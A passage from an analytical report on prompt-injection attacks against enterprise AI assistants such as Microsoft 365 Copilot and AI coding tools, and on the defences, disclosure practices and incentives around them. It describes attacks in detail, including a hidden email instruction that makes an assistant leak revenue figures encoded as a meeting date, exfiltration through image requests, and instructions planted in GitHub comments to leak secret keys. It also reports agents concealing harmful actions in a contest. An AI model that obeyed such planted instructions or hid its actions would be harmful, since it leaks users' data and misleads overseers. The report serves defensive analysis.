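is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 129 trials that is 2.3 per cent. This also assumes that the scenarios are typical of what attackers will try, which is doubtful when attackers look for whatever the tests left out.

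### Using only what every recipient may see

Other defences limit what enters the context. Companies can keep external email out of Copilot, as described earlier, which removes untrusted text. In *Position*, Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose removing private data instead, by checking the permissions of everyone who will read the answer. They call this participant-aware access control.

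They illustrate the problem with the example of an email assistant. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message for her assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose a day of the month that matches the number of millions. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant searches her mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd in the date, so she approves the draft and sends Bob the figure.

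A day of the month carries at most log₂ 31 ≈ 5 bits, so Bob would need many messages to steal a long document this way. But even a single number can be valuable, such as the price in a sealed bid.

The attack is hard to filter because the same request could be legitimate. Alice's manager might well ask for the project's revenue in an email, whereas Bob's request is improper because he has no right to the answer. Filtering outgoing text does not help, because the text contains only an ordinary date. Alice's review does not help either, since she cannot know what the date means.

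Under the rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose, the assistant may use a document only if every participant has permission to read it. If P is the set of participants and R(d) the set of people who may read document d, the condition is

P ⊆ R(d)

Suppose Alice replies to Bob and copies in Charlie. The assistant may use a price list that all three can read, but not a contract that only Alice and Charlie can read or the revenue report that only Alice can read. If Alice reviews drafts, the assistant can ask for her consent to use such a document, but an assistant that sends mail without review has to leave it out.

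The same rule applies to shared documents. If Alice asks an assistant to improve a text that Bob can also read, the assistant is not allowed to use her private files, because Bob could have hidden an instruction in the text.

#### What the rule costs

Bhatt and colleagues discuss the loss of usefulness but do not measure it. The loss would probably be greatest for mail to customers and suppliers, who seldom have permission to open a company's files. If a customer asked about a late delivery, the assistant could draft a reply using earlier correspondence with that customer but not the internal shipping record, unless the employee consented. An employee who answers dozens of such emails a day would get as many requests for consent and might start to accept them without reading them.

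The rule also depends on accurate permissions. If the revenue report is open to all staff by mistake and Bob is a colleague, the check lets it through.

The rule also would not have stopped EchoLeak in its simplest form. The employee in that attack asked a question for her own use, so she was the only participant, and she had permission to read everything Copilot retrieved. The attacker received the data through an image request and did not appear on any list of recipients. To stop the attack, the software would have to count the sender of every retrieved email as a participant or block the image request.

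#### Models trained on company documents

A company can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own documents. The model may then reveal information from them to employees who could not open the originals. Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle, so an employee may use the model only if they have permission to read every document in its training data.

This forces a choice between serving many users and learning from many documents. In a hypothetical company, all 100 employees may read 50 general documents, and the ten HR staff among them may also read 400 confidential ones. A model for all employees can learn from 50 documents, while a model for HR can learn from 450. One way to compare the two is to multiply users by documents, which gives 5,000 for the general model and 4,500 for the HR model. The general model scores higher, even though it would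 be of little use to HR.

Finding the best combination is computationally hard in a large company because the number of possible groups is enormous. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut that starts from the groups already on the company's access lists. Microsoft offers this method to customers in Copilot Tuning, which covers only the training of models, not the rule for drafted replies.

### Rules on data flow and tool calls

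Designers of other defences assume that someone will fool the model, so they limit what can happen next. In one such design, CaMeL, the software plans the steps of a task from the user's request alone and fixes them before the model reads any untrusted content. If an employee asks for a summary of today's mail, the plan might be to fetch the messages and summarise them. An email containing instructions to forward a contract cannot add a forwarding step.

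Pant and colleagues' theorem does not cover CaMeL, because software outside the model decides on the steps. CaMeL's disadvantage is that the steps of some legitimate tasks depend on what a message says. For example, an assistant with a fixed plan cannot simply "do whatever the client asks in this email".

Fixing the plan does not stop Bob's attack either, because Alice did want the assistant to read his email, search her mailbox and write a reply. Bob's instruction changes only what the assistant looks for and what the reply contains. CaMeL also enforces rules on where data may go, but Bhatt and colleagues argue that hidden codes, such as a meaningful date, can get around these rules.

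Microsoft's FIDES uses information flow control, which PYMNTS describes as a deterministic way to prevent indirect injection, meaning that the same rule applies every time. Information flow control generally attaches labels to data and carries them over to whatever the system produces from that data. In its strictest form, any reply the model wrote after reading a confidential file would count as confidential, even if it contained only a date. Software could then block the reply to Bob without interpreting the code, but it would also block an innocent reply written after reading the same file.

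### Exits, approval and logs

After an assistant has written its answer, software can still control where the contents go. Copilot uses link redaction and Content Security Policies for this, but EchoLeak and its successors got around them through formats and services that Microsoft had overlooked. OpenAI's main protection at this stage is Safe Url. According to Blockchain News, it detects when an agent is about to send conversation data to a third party, shows the user the data that would be sent, and either asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

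An approval prompt that shows the data is better than one that only asks whether to "continue", because the user can judge the content. This works well for a password but badly for a coded date. Approval also fails if the assistant asks about the wrong action, as in the ReLeak attack, which hid a link in a saved file.

Users often have only the assistant's own account of what it did. In Gray Swan's contest, roughly half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful actions also passed the test for concealment, as did about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's. Most agent products can display a history of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues think it is too long and complex for most people to check.

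Logs cannot prevent a theft, but if they are complete enough, they can help a company discover one and find out what it lost. Copilot's audit log was not complete enough before August 2025.

### Better models or firmer limits

Researchers disagree about how far a company should rely on the model and its filters. One argument for relying on them is that they have measurably improved. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports tests in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. With no extra safeguards, 8.0 per cent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The company's older safeguards lowered this to 7.6 per cent, and its improved ones to 1.4 per cent.

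Better models also protect against attacks that don't steal data. For example, an instruction planted in an email can make the assistant put a false security warning in its summary. A model that ignores the instruction stops this attack, while a rule about where data may go does not. Better models also let employees keep using the assistant for customers' mail and connected files.

Supporters of layered filters can add that an attacker has to get past all of them. If three layers each stopped 90 per cent of attacks independently, only

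0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one attack in a thousand, would get through. In practice the layers tend to fail together, because a text disguised as office mail is more likely to fool both the classifier and the model. Nasr and colleagues still got through when they combined several filters.

Bhatt and colleagues want limits that hold even when the model obeys the attacker, because a probabilistic defence always leaves some chance that an attack will succeed. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what an agent does, and Kurakin and colleagues conclude that hardening the model is probably not enough by itself. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

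David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, from the same month, supports this view. If a language model is an "inherently confusable" deputy, its safety depends on limiting the harm it can do when confused.

Firm limits fail as well. Researchers got past two fixed rules at Microsoft, its Content Security Policy and the network isolation around Copilot's code interpreter. Engineers can find the gap in a fixed rule and close it permanently, whereas a model that resists one wording of an attack may follow the next. But a limit covers only what its designers thought of, and it makes the assistant less useful even when there is no attack.

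The test results support firm limits wherever one successful attack would do serious harm. Anyone can email an employee repeatedly, and attackers' models are improving along with the defenders'. Holding attackers to a 2 per cent success rate in 15 attempts is good by current standards, but few companies would accept that risk for an unannounced merger. For less sensitive material, the same rate may be acceptable in return for an assistant that can read everything.

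### Settings a company can change

A company can change what its AI assistant reads and can reach, but it cannot retrain the vendor's model or edit the vendor's list of trusted domains.

| Change | What it would hinder | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep external email away from Copilot | Attacks that arrive by email, such as EchoLeak and ReLeak | No help with customers' mail; links and shared files still work |
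| Bar Copilot from items with a confidentiality label | Theft of those items, however the attack arrives | Staff must label items correctly, and Microsoft's filter has failed before |
| Hide sensitive sites from Copilot's search | Searches that an attacker makes it run | Employees can no longer ask about those sites |
| Allow only reviewed applications to connect | Broad access for unknown suppliers, as in the Vercel theft | Employees wait for approval; a reviewed supplier can still lose its tokens |

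The first change protects most against strangers, but it suits a legal or finance team better than a sales team, which works largely with outside mail. If a product allows different rules for different groups, a company can apply the strict ones only to the groups where a leak would do the most harm. For agents that can take actions, the company can also require approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, but not for routine searches.

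A company can check these settings by sending its own staff harmless test messages, such as one asking the assistant to end its summary with an unusual word. If the assistant does so, outside text can still steer it, but if it doesn't, that is much weaker evidence that the settings work. By the 3 / n rule, 20 failed attempts would still be compatible with a success rate of about 15 per cent, and real attackers would choose their wording more carefully.

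## Why defences fall behind

Newer models resist planted instructions better than older ones, yet researchers could still use an email to take company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot in the summer of 2026. Possible causes of this lag include how vendors fix flaws, how quickly they release features, sparse public records and commercial incentives. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

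### Repairs that leave the weakness in place

The best-supported cause is that vendors usually block the route an attack took, but the model still follows instructions in untrusted text. An attack on three AI coding tools shows this clearly because the researcher later described the vendors' changes. Like office assistants, coding tools read strangers' text with access to secrets.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how security engineer Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins University researchers planted instructions in GitHub comments and titles. Tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub read this text while working and leaked secret keys. Anthropic removed one command from its agent, Google added protective wording to its system instructions, and GitHub classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. Guan says that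 Google's agent kept all its capabilities. He predicts that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, though he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

Copilot's history supports the same conclusion over a longer period. More than a year after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, an email disguised as routine business still steered Copilot. According to Cato's report, quoted by Fadilpašić, Copilot treated the retrieved text as "authority over its actions". If Copilot's flaws had been unrelated coding mistakes, each repair should have forced the next attacker to find a new way to steer the model as well as a new way to get data out.

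This explains why attacks recur, but not why any particular repair was slow. Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch, though the design of language models did not require the repair to take that long.

### New features and cheaper attempts

New features give attackers more combinations to try. Suppose an assistant reads six kinds of outside content and has four ways to contact a server, which makes

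6 × 4 = 24

combinations of entry and exit. Closing one exit leaves 18. Adding one feature that both reads outside content and fetches addresses raises the original 24 to 7 × 5 = 35. Most combinations will not work in practice, but somebody has to check them.

Two of the three ReLeak exits, file creation and the code interpreter, were features that go beyond answering questions. Cato's researchers concluded that as Copilot gains more ways to act, "that familiar weakness gains more ways out", Infosecurity Magazine reports. But the third exit was an image, and EchoLeak and SearchLeak also relied on nothing newer than searching mail and displaying pictures. New features therefore explain part of the lag, but Copilot would have had serious flaws without them.

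Ravia attributes the failure of injection detectors to a shortage of realistic examples, an explanation that was reasonable in early 2025 but is weaker now. Gray Swan's contest alone produced 8,648 successful attacks, and OpenAI continuously generates new ones with GPT-Red. Developers may still lack the right kind of examples, since contest entries are not real office mail and companies rarely share their mailboxes. Even with a very large collection, some attacks would still be hard to detect because they read like a colleague's request.

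Attackers can now also try variants cheaply. If a share p of variants gets past a filter, an attacker needs on average

1 / p

attempts to find one. Suppose p is one in 1,000. Someone who spends ten minutes on each attempt needs about 167 hours. If an AI agent's attempts cost five cents each, the same search costs $50. A filter that is ten times better raises the human effort to almost a year of full-time work, which would put off most people, but the agent's bill rises only to $500.

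The prices are invented, but Cato used AI agents to find ReLeak, so the method works on a real product. AI agents cannot explain the earlier lag, because Aim's researchers found EchoLeak by reverse-engineering Copilot over about three months. Vendors can also use AI agents to search for flaws, before release and with full knowledge of their own systems. Microsoft does find some flaws internally, and credits one of its employees with finding a Copilot flaw that it published in May 2026. Cheap searches will hurt defenders most where outsiders search more thoroughly than the vendor does.

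### Changes that arrive switched on

Microsoft changes Copilot on its own servers and notifies administrators through its Message Center. In *5 Copilot Updates IT Admins Need to Know This Quarter*, Jain (2026) counts hundreds of notices in one quarter, dozens of them about Copilot. Her article appears on the site of a company that helps customers manage such changes and therefore has an interest in making the task look large.

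Administrators may have little time to decide whether to accept a change to an AI assistant. On 9 July 2026, Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) announced that Copilot would offer models operated by OpenAI as a subprocessor, an outside company that handles customers' data on a supplier's behalf. The setting was off at first, but Microsoft would switch it on on 24 July unless the administrator opted out. Microsoft revised the notice on 14 July, ten days before the deadline.

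Microsoft had done much the same with Anthropic's models the previous winter. According to Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), two of Copilot's built-in agents would stay available to licensed users even if an administrator had disabled agents.

| Change | Announced | In effect | Days | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and Analyst remain when agents are off | 12 November 2025 | 15 December 2025 | 33 | On |
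| Anthropic's models | 8 December 2025 | 7 January 2026 | 30 | On for most commercial customers; off in the EU, the EFTA countries and the UK |
| Models operated by OpenAI | 9 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 15 | On |

Models differ widely in how well they resist injection, so an administrator who had tested Copilot with harmless planted messages would have to repeat the test after a change of model. Controls can also arrive later than the feature. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) complains that audit records had lacked detail when the Researcher agent used Anthropic's models, and that Microsoft seemed to have rushed the feature out.

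Other features followed the same pattern. Collab365's *SharePoint Copilot preview shifts to opt-out in June* reports that licensed users would see a Copilot button throughout SharePoint unless an administrator blocked it. Copilot would still follow existing permissions, so the change gave users no new access, but it made overshared files easier to find. Microsoft (2025) also planned to install the Copilot app automatically on Windows computers that have its office programs, except in the European Economic Area.

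Microsoft does not turn on every feature by default. In June 2026 it released browser use for Copilot Cowork, its product for longer tasks, but left the feature off until an administrator enabled it, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork generally available today*. This caution was sensible because browsing exposes an assistant to far more outside text than adding a button does.

These defaults leave customers less time to assess a change, but there is little evidence that they caused the lag, and no published attack on Copilot depended on any of them. An older default, which lets Copilot use email from outside the company unless an administrator restricts it, matters more because both EchoLeak and ReLeak began with such email.

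Security guidance changes much more slowly than the products. OWASP published its first list of risks for language-model applications in 2023, and its next full edition was for 2025. A list updated that rarely cannot cover a feature that a vendor announces two weeks before switching it on. But slow guidance does not explain the attacks well, because the general risk was already known. Ravia classifies EchoLeak mainly under OWASP's existing entry on prompt injection, and Greshake and colleagues had described attacks by email in 2023. Microsoft had even built safeguards against them, but it had no reliable remedy.

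### Thin public records

For years, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVE) left out most flaws in cloud services. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a rule added in 2019 allowed a cloud flaw to receive a CVE number if customers or other companies had to act to fix it. Vendors usually did not tell the public about flaws they could fix alone.

Microsoft changed its policy in June 2024, promising in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issue CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers didn't need to act. Revised rules for the CVE programme encouraged this. They state that vendors "SHOULD" publish a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if it requires action or risk assessment by somebody else. This is a recommendation, so vendors can still choose not to publish.

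Three records that Microsoft published on 7 May 2026 show what customers get under the new policy. *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the first flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 7.5. According to the record, an attacker needed neither an account nor any action by the user, nobody had exploited the flaw, and Microsoft had already fixed it. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes the second flaw, CVE-2026-26164, in one sentence: an outsider could disclose information over a network because Copilot did not make its output safe for another component. The third record (Microsoft, 2026) concerns Copilot Chat in the Edge browser and is equally brief.

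A security team reading the first two records cannot tell how an attack would have begun, what data it could have reached, or when the company was exposed. The team therefore doesn't know which logs to examine. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026), a summary by a security company, can give customers only general advice, such as limiting who has access to Copilot.

Microsoft reserved CVE-2026-26164 on 11 February, 85 days before it published the record. Vendors can reserve numbers in batches before they need them, so this does not prove that Microsoft knew of the flaw in February. The delay is clearer with ReLeak, because Microsoft fixed two of those flaws on 11 and 15 November 2026, but their records were still empty when Cato published the attacks on 3 December.

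The policy also does not cover flaws that Microsoft rates below critical, such as the gap in Copilot's audit log. Customers had to work out for themselves how far they could trust their old logs, which seems to be the sort of "risk assessment" that the programme's rules refer to.

Anthropic, GitHub and Google paid Guan for his reports on their coding tools but issued no CVE numbers or advisories, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Anthropic did add to the security notes in its documentation. Some developers pin such tools to an older version. Without a CVE number, their vulnerability scanners have no identifier to check for, and they may never learn that they should update.

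The Next Web links the vendors' reluctance to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents, but does not accept this as an excuse for silence. The existing CVE system can handle such flaws. Microsoft has been issuing CVE numbers for Copilot since at least EchoLeak, and the article mentions three for one of Anthropic's own products.

Better records would let customers assess past exposure and let other vendors learn from a flaw, but they would probably have prevented few of the Copilot attacks. Microsoft knew everything about Reprompt while repairing it, yet did not fix CoSnitch, which used the same kind of link in the same product, until August 2026. A detailed account of one flaw can also help criminals look for the next.

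### What existing security tools see

Most companies already have tools that look for break-ins and leaks, but these attacks gave those tools little to detect.

A mail filter checks incoming messages for malware, forged senders and dangerous links. The EchoLeak email was ordinary text. SearchLeak needed a link, but The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that it led to a genuine microsoft.com address. A filter that checks a site's reputation would therefore have approved it.

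A data-loss tool scans outgoing data for confidential material, such as card numbers in an email or a labelled file in an upload. An assistant can instead reword one sentence from a confidential file and put it in the address of a picture, where the tool finds neither a label nor a familiar pattern. The address is also on a Microsoft domain, and a company that trusts Microsoft's domains may not inspect requests to them at all.

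An endpoint monitor tracks what programs do on an employee's computer. It would record the browser loading a picture from a Microsoft service, which is routine. Microsoft's server then sends the data to the attacker's server, outside the company's network.

Lior Adar, the Varonis researcher who wrote about CoSnitch, told Alger that most companies' security tools have "a complete blind spot here because the traffic looks legitimate". Varonis sells an alternative to those tools, but the path the data takes supports his claim. He advises companies to treat assistants as "privileged insiders" and to disconnect every application that an assistant does not need.

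The vendor is in a much better position, because it can connect the retrieved email, the model's answer and the outgoing request. Customers could do some of this if vendors gave them logs of all three. The blind spot is a strong explanation for why an attack might go unnoticed, but it explains less about why attacks succeed, since a tool that recognised the outgoing request would often do so after the data had gone.

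### Incentives

Buyers want an assistant that can read everything relevant, including what outsiders send, and do something useful with it. Ori Lahav, who discovered ChatMate, said at a press briefing in Tokyo in November 2026 that the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta are what make assistants useful, and that all three are growing, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*. A vendor that removed one of the three would reduce the risk for every customer but have a worse product to sell.

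It is harder to show that this pressure led to any particular flaw. Microsoft's defaults fit the idea, since more people use a feature that is already on. But Microsoft also left browser use off and kept Anthropic's models off for its British and EU customers. Commercial pressure therefore does not settle every decision, and customers or regulators who insist on cautious defaults can apparently get them.

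Payments to researchers who report flaws vary widely. Microsoft paid $48,000 for the ChatMate report, which it received in February 2026 and acted on by April. Anthropic paid Guan $100 for a flaw it rated 9.4 out of 10, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid $1,337. These sums are not directly comparable, because the products differ and ChatMate also involved a flaw in Microsoft's cloud platform. Still, few people could afford to spend three months on an assistant for $100, and those who continue are likely to work for companies that profit from publicity. That publicity can exaggerate the danger that real flaws pose to the average customer.

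### The case that the lag is overstated

A cloud repair reaches every customer at once, whereas a company using installed software can stay vulnerable for years after the vendor has published a fix. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Quietly Patches 8 Critical Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that Microsoft repairs cloud flaws before customers hear of them. Microsoft spent months on some repairs, but the delay would have been more damaging if customers had then needed more months to install them. Customers did have to act on a flaw in Copilot Chat in Edge, CVE-2026-58616, according to Microsoft (2026).

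Copilot's record also looks less alarming beside that of ordinary cloud software. The eight flaws that Security Point Break describes appeared on a single day, affected services such as Microsoft's identity system, and included five with the maximum CVSS score of 10. People don't generally conclude from such flaws that cloud computing can't be defended. Constant examination of a complex product will keep turning up serious flaws. Some of Copilot's, such as the streaming race, were ordinary programming errors.

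Researchers found the named Copilot flaws before any known use by criminals. But such use is hard to detect, so criminals may have exploited the flaws unnoticed, and the researchers may have been lucky to find them first. Criminals did exploit a 2025 flaw in Power Pages, Microsoft's website builder, before the company fixed it. The Next Web also mentions an AI purchasing agent that approved $5 million in fraudulent orders after attackers altered its memory, but the article does not name the company involved, so the case is weak evidence.

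Thieves may have had easier methods than injection. A stolen password or access token can open a whole mailbox and keep working for days, whereas an injected instruction returns only what fits into an answer, if it works at all. The Drift thieves took data from Salesforce on a large scale without deceiving a model. Nobody has published a comparison of the effort each method takes, but criminals' preference for tokens and passwords suggests that injection was less worthwhile. Companies can't rely on that preference to last, because automated searches make injection attacks easier and each new connector increases what an attack can yield.

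Some design limits have held. In the published accounts of attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the attacker never obtained a file that the victim had no permission to open. Because Copilot could not send mail without approval, researchers also had to look for indirect ways to get data out, which Microsoft could block once it knew of them. These limits work regardless of what the model has read because ordinary software enforces them.

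Together, these arguments are convincing evidence that the lag has so far done companies little documented harm, but less convincing evidence that defenders are catching up. The eight cloud flaws were in different services and had different causes, while an outsider's email could steer Copilot both before and after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

### Signs that the gap is closing

The most informative test would repeat Cato's search on each major release of an assistant, using the best attacking model then available and a fixed budget. It would have to target the finished product with all its safeguards. Defences would be gaining if the search found fewer complete attacks, or needed many more attempts to find one, even though the attacking models had improved. A falling success rate for a list of old attacks would be much weaker evidence of progress.

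The kind of flaw that researchers report would also matter. If they found a new way to get data out of Copilot but could no longer use an email to make the model send data that way, the weakness behind EchoLeak would have shrunk. It would also have shrunk if a vendor added several features that read outside content or contact servers, and researchers searching just as hard as before found no new way to steal data through them.

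Vendors could also report when each flaw appeared and ended, which logs they searched for signs of abuse, and how many customers were affected. If vendors' own staff found a rising share of flaws, that would suggest internal testing was overtaking outside research, provided that outsiders were looking as hard as before. The absence of known victims would be stronger evidence if customers had logs linking each retrieved message to the requests that followed it.
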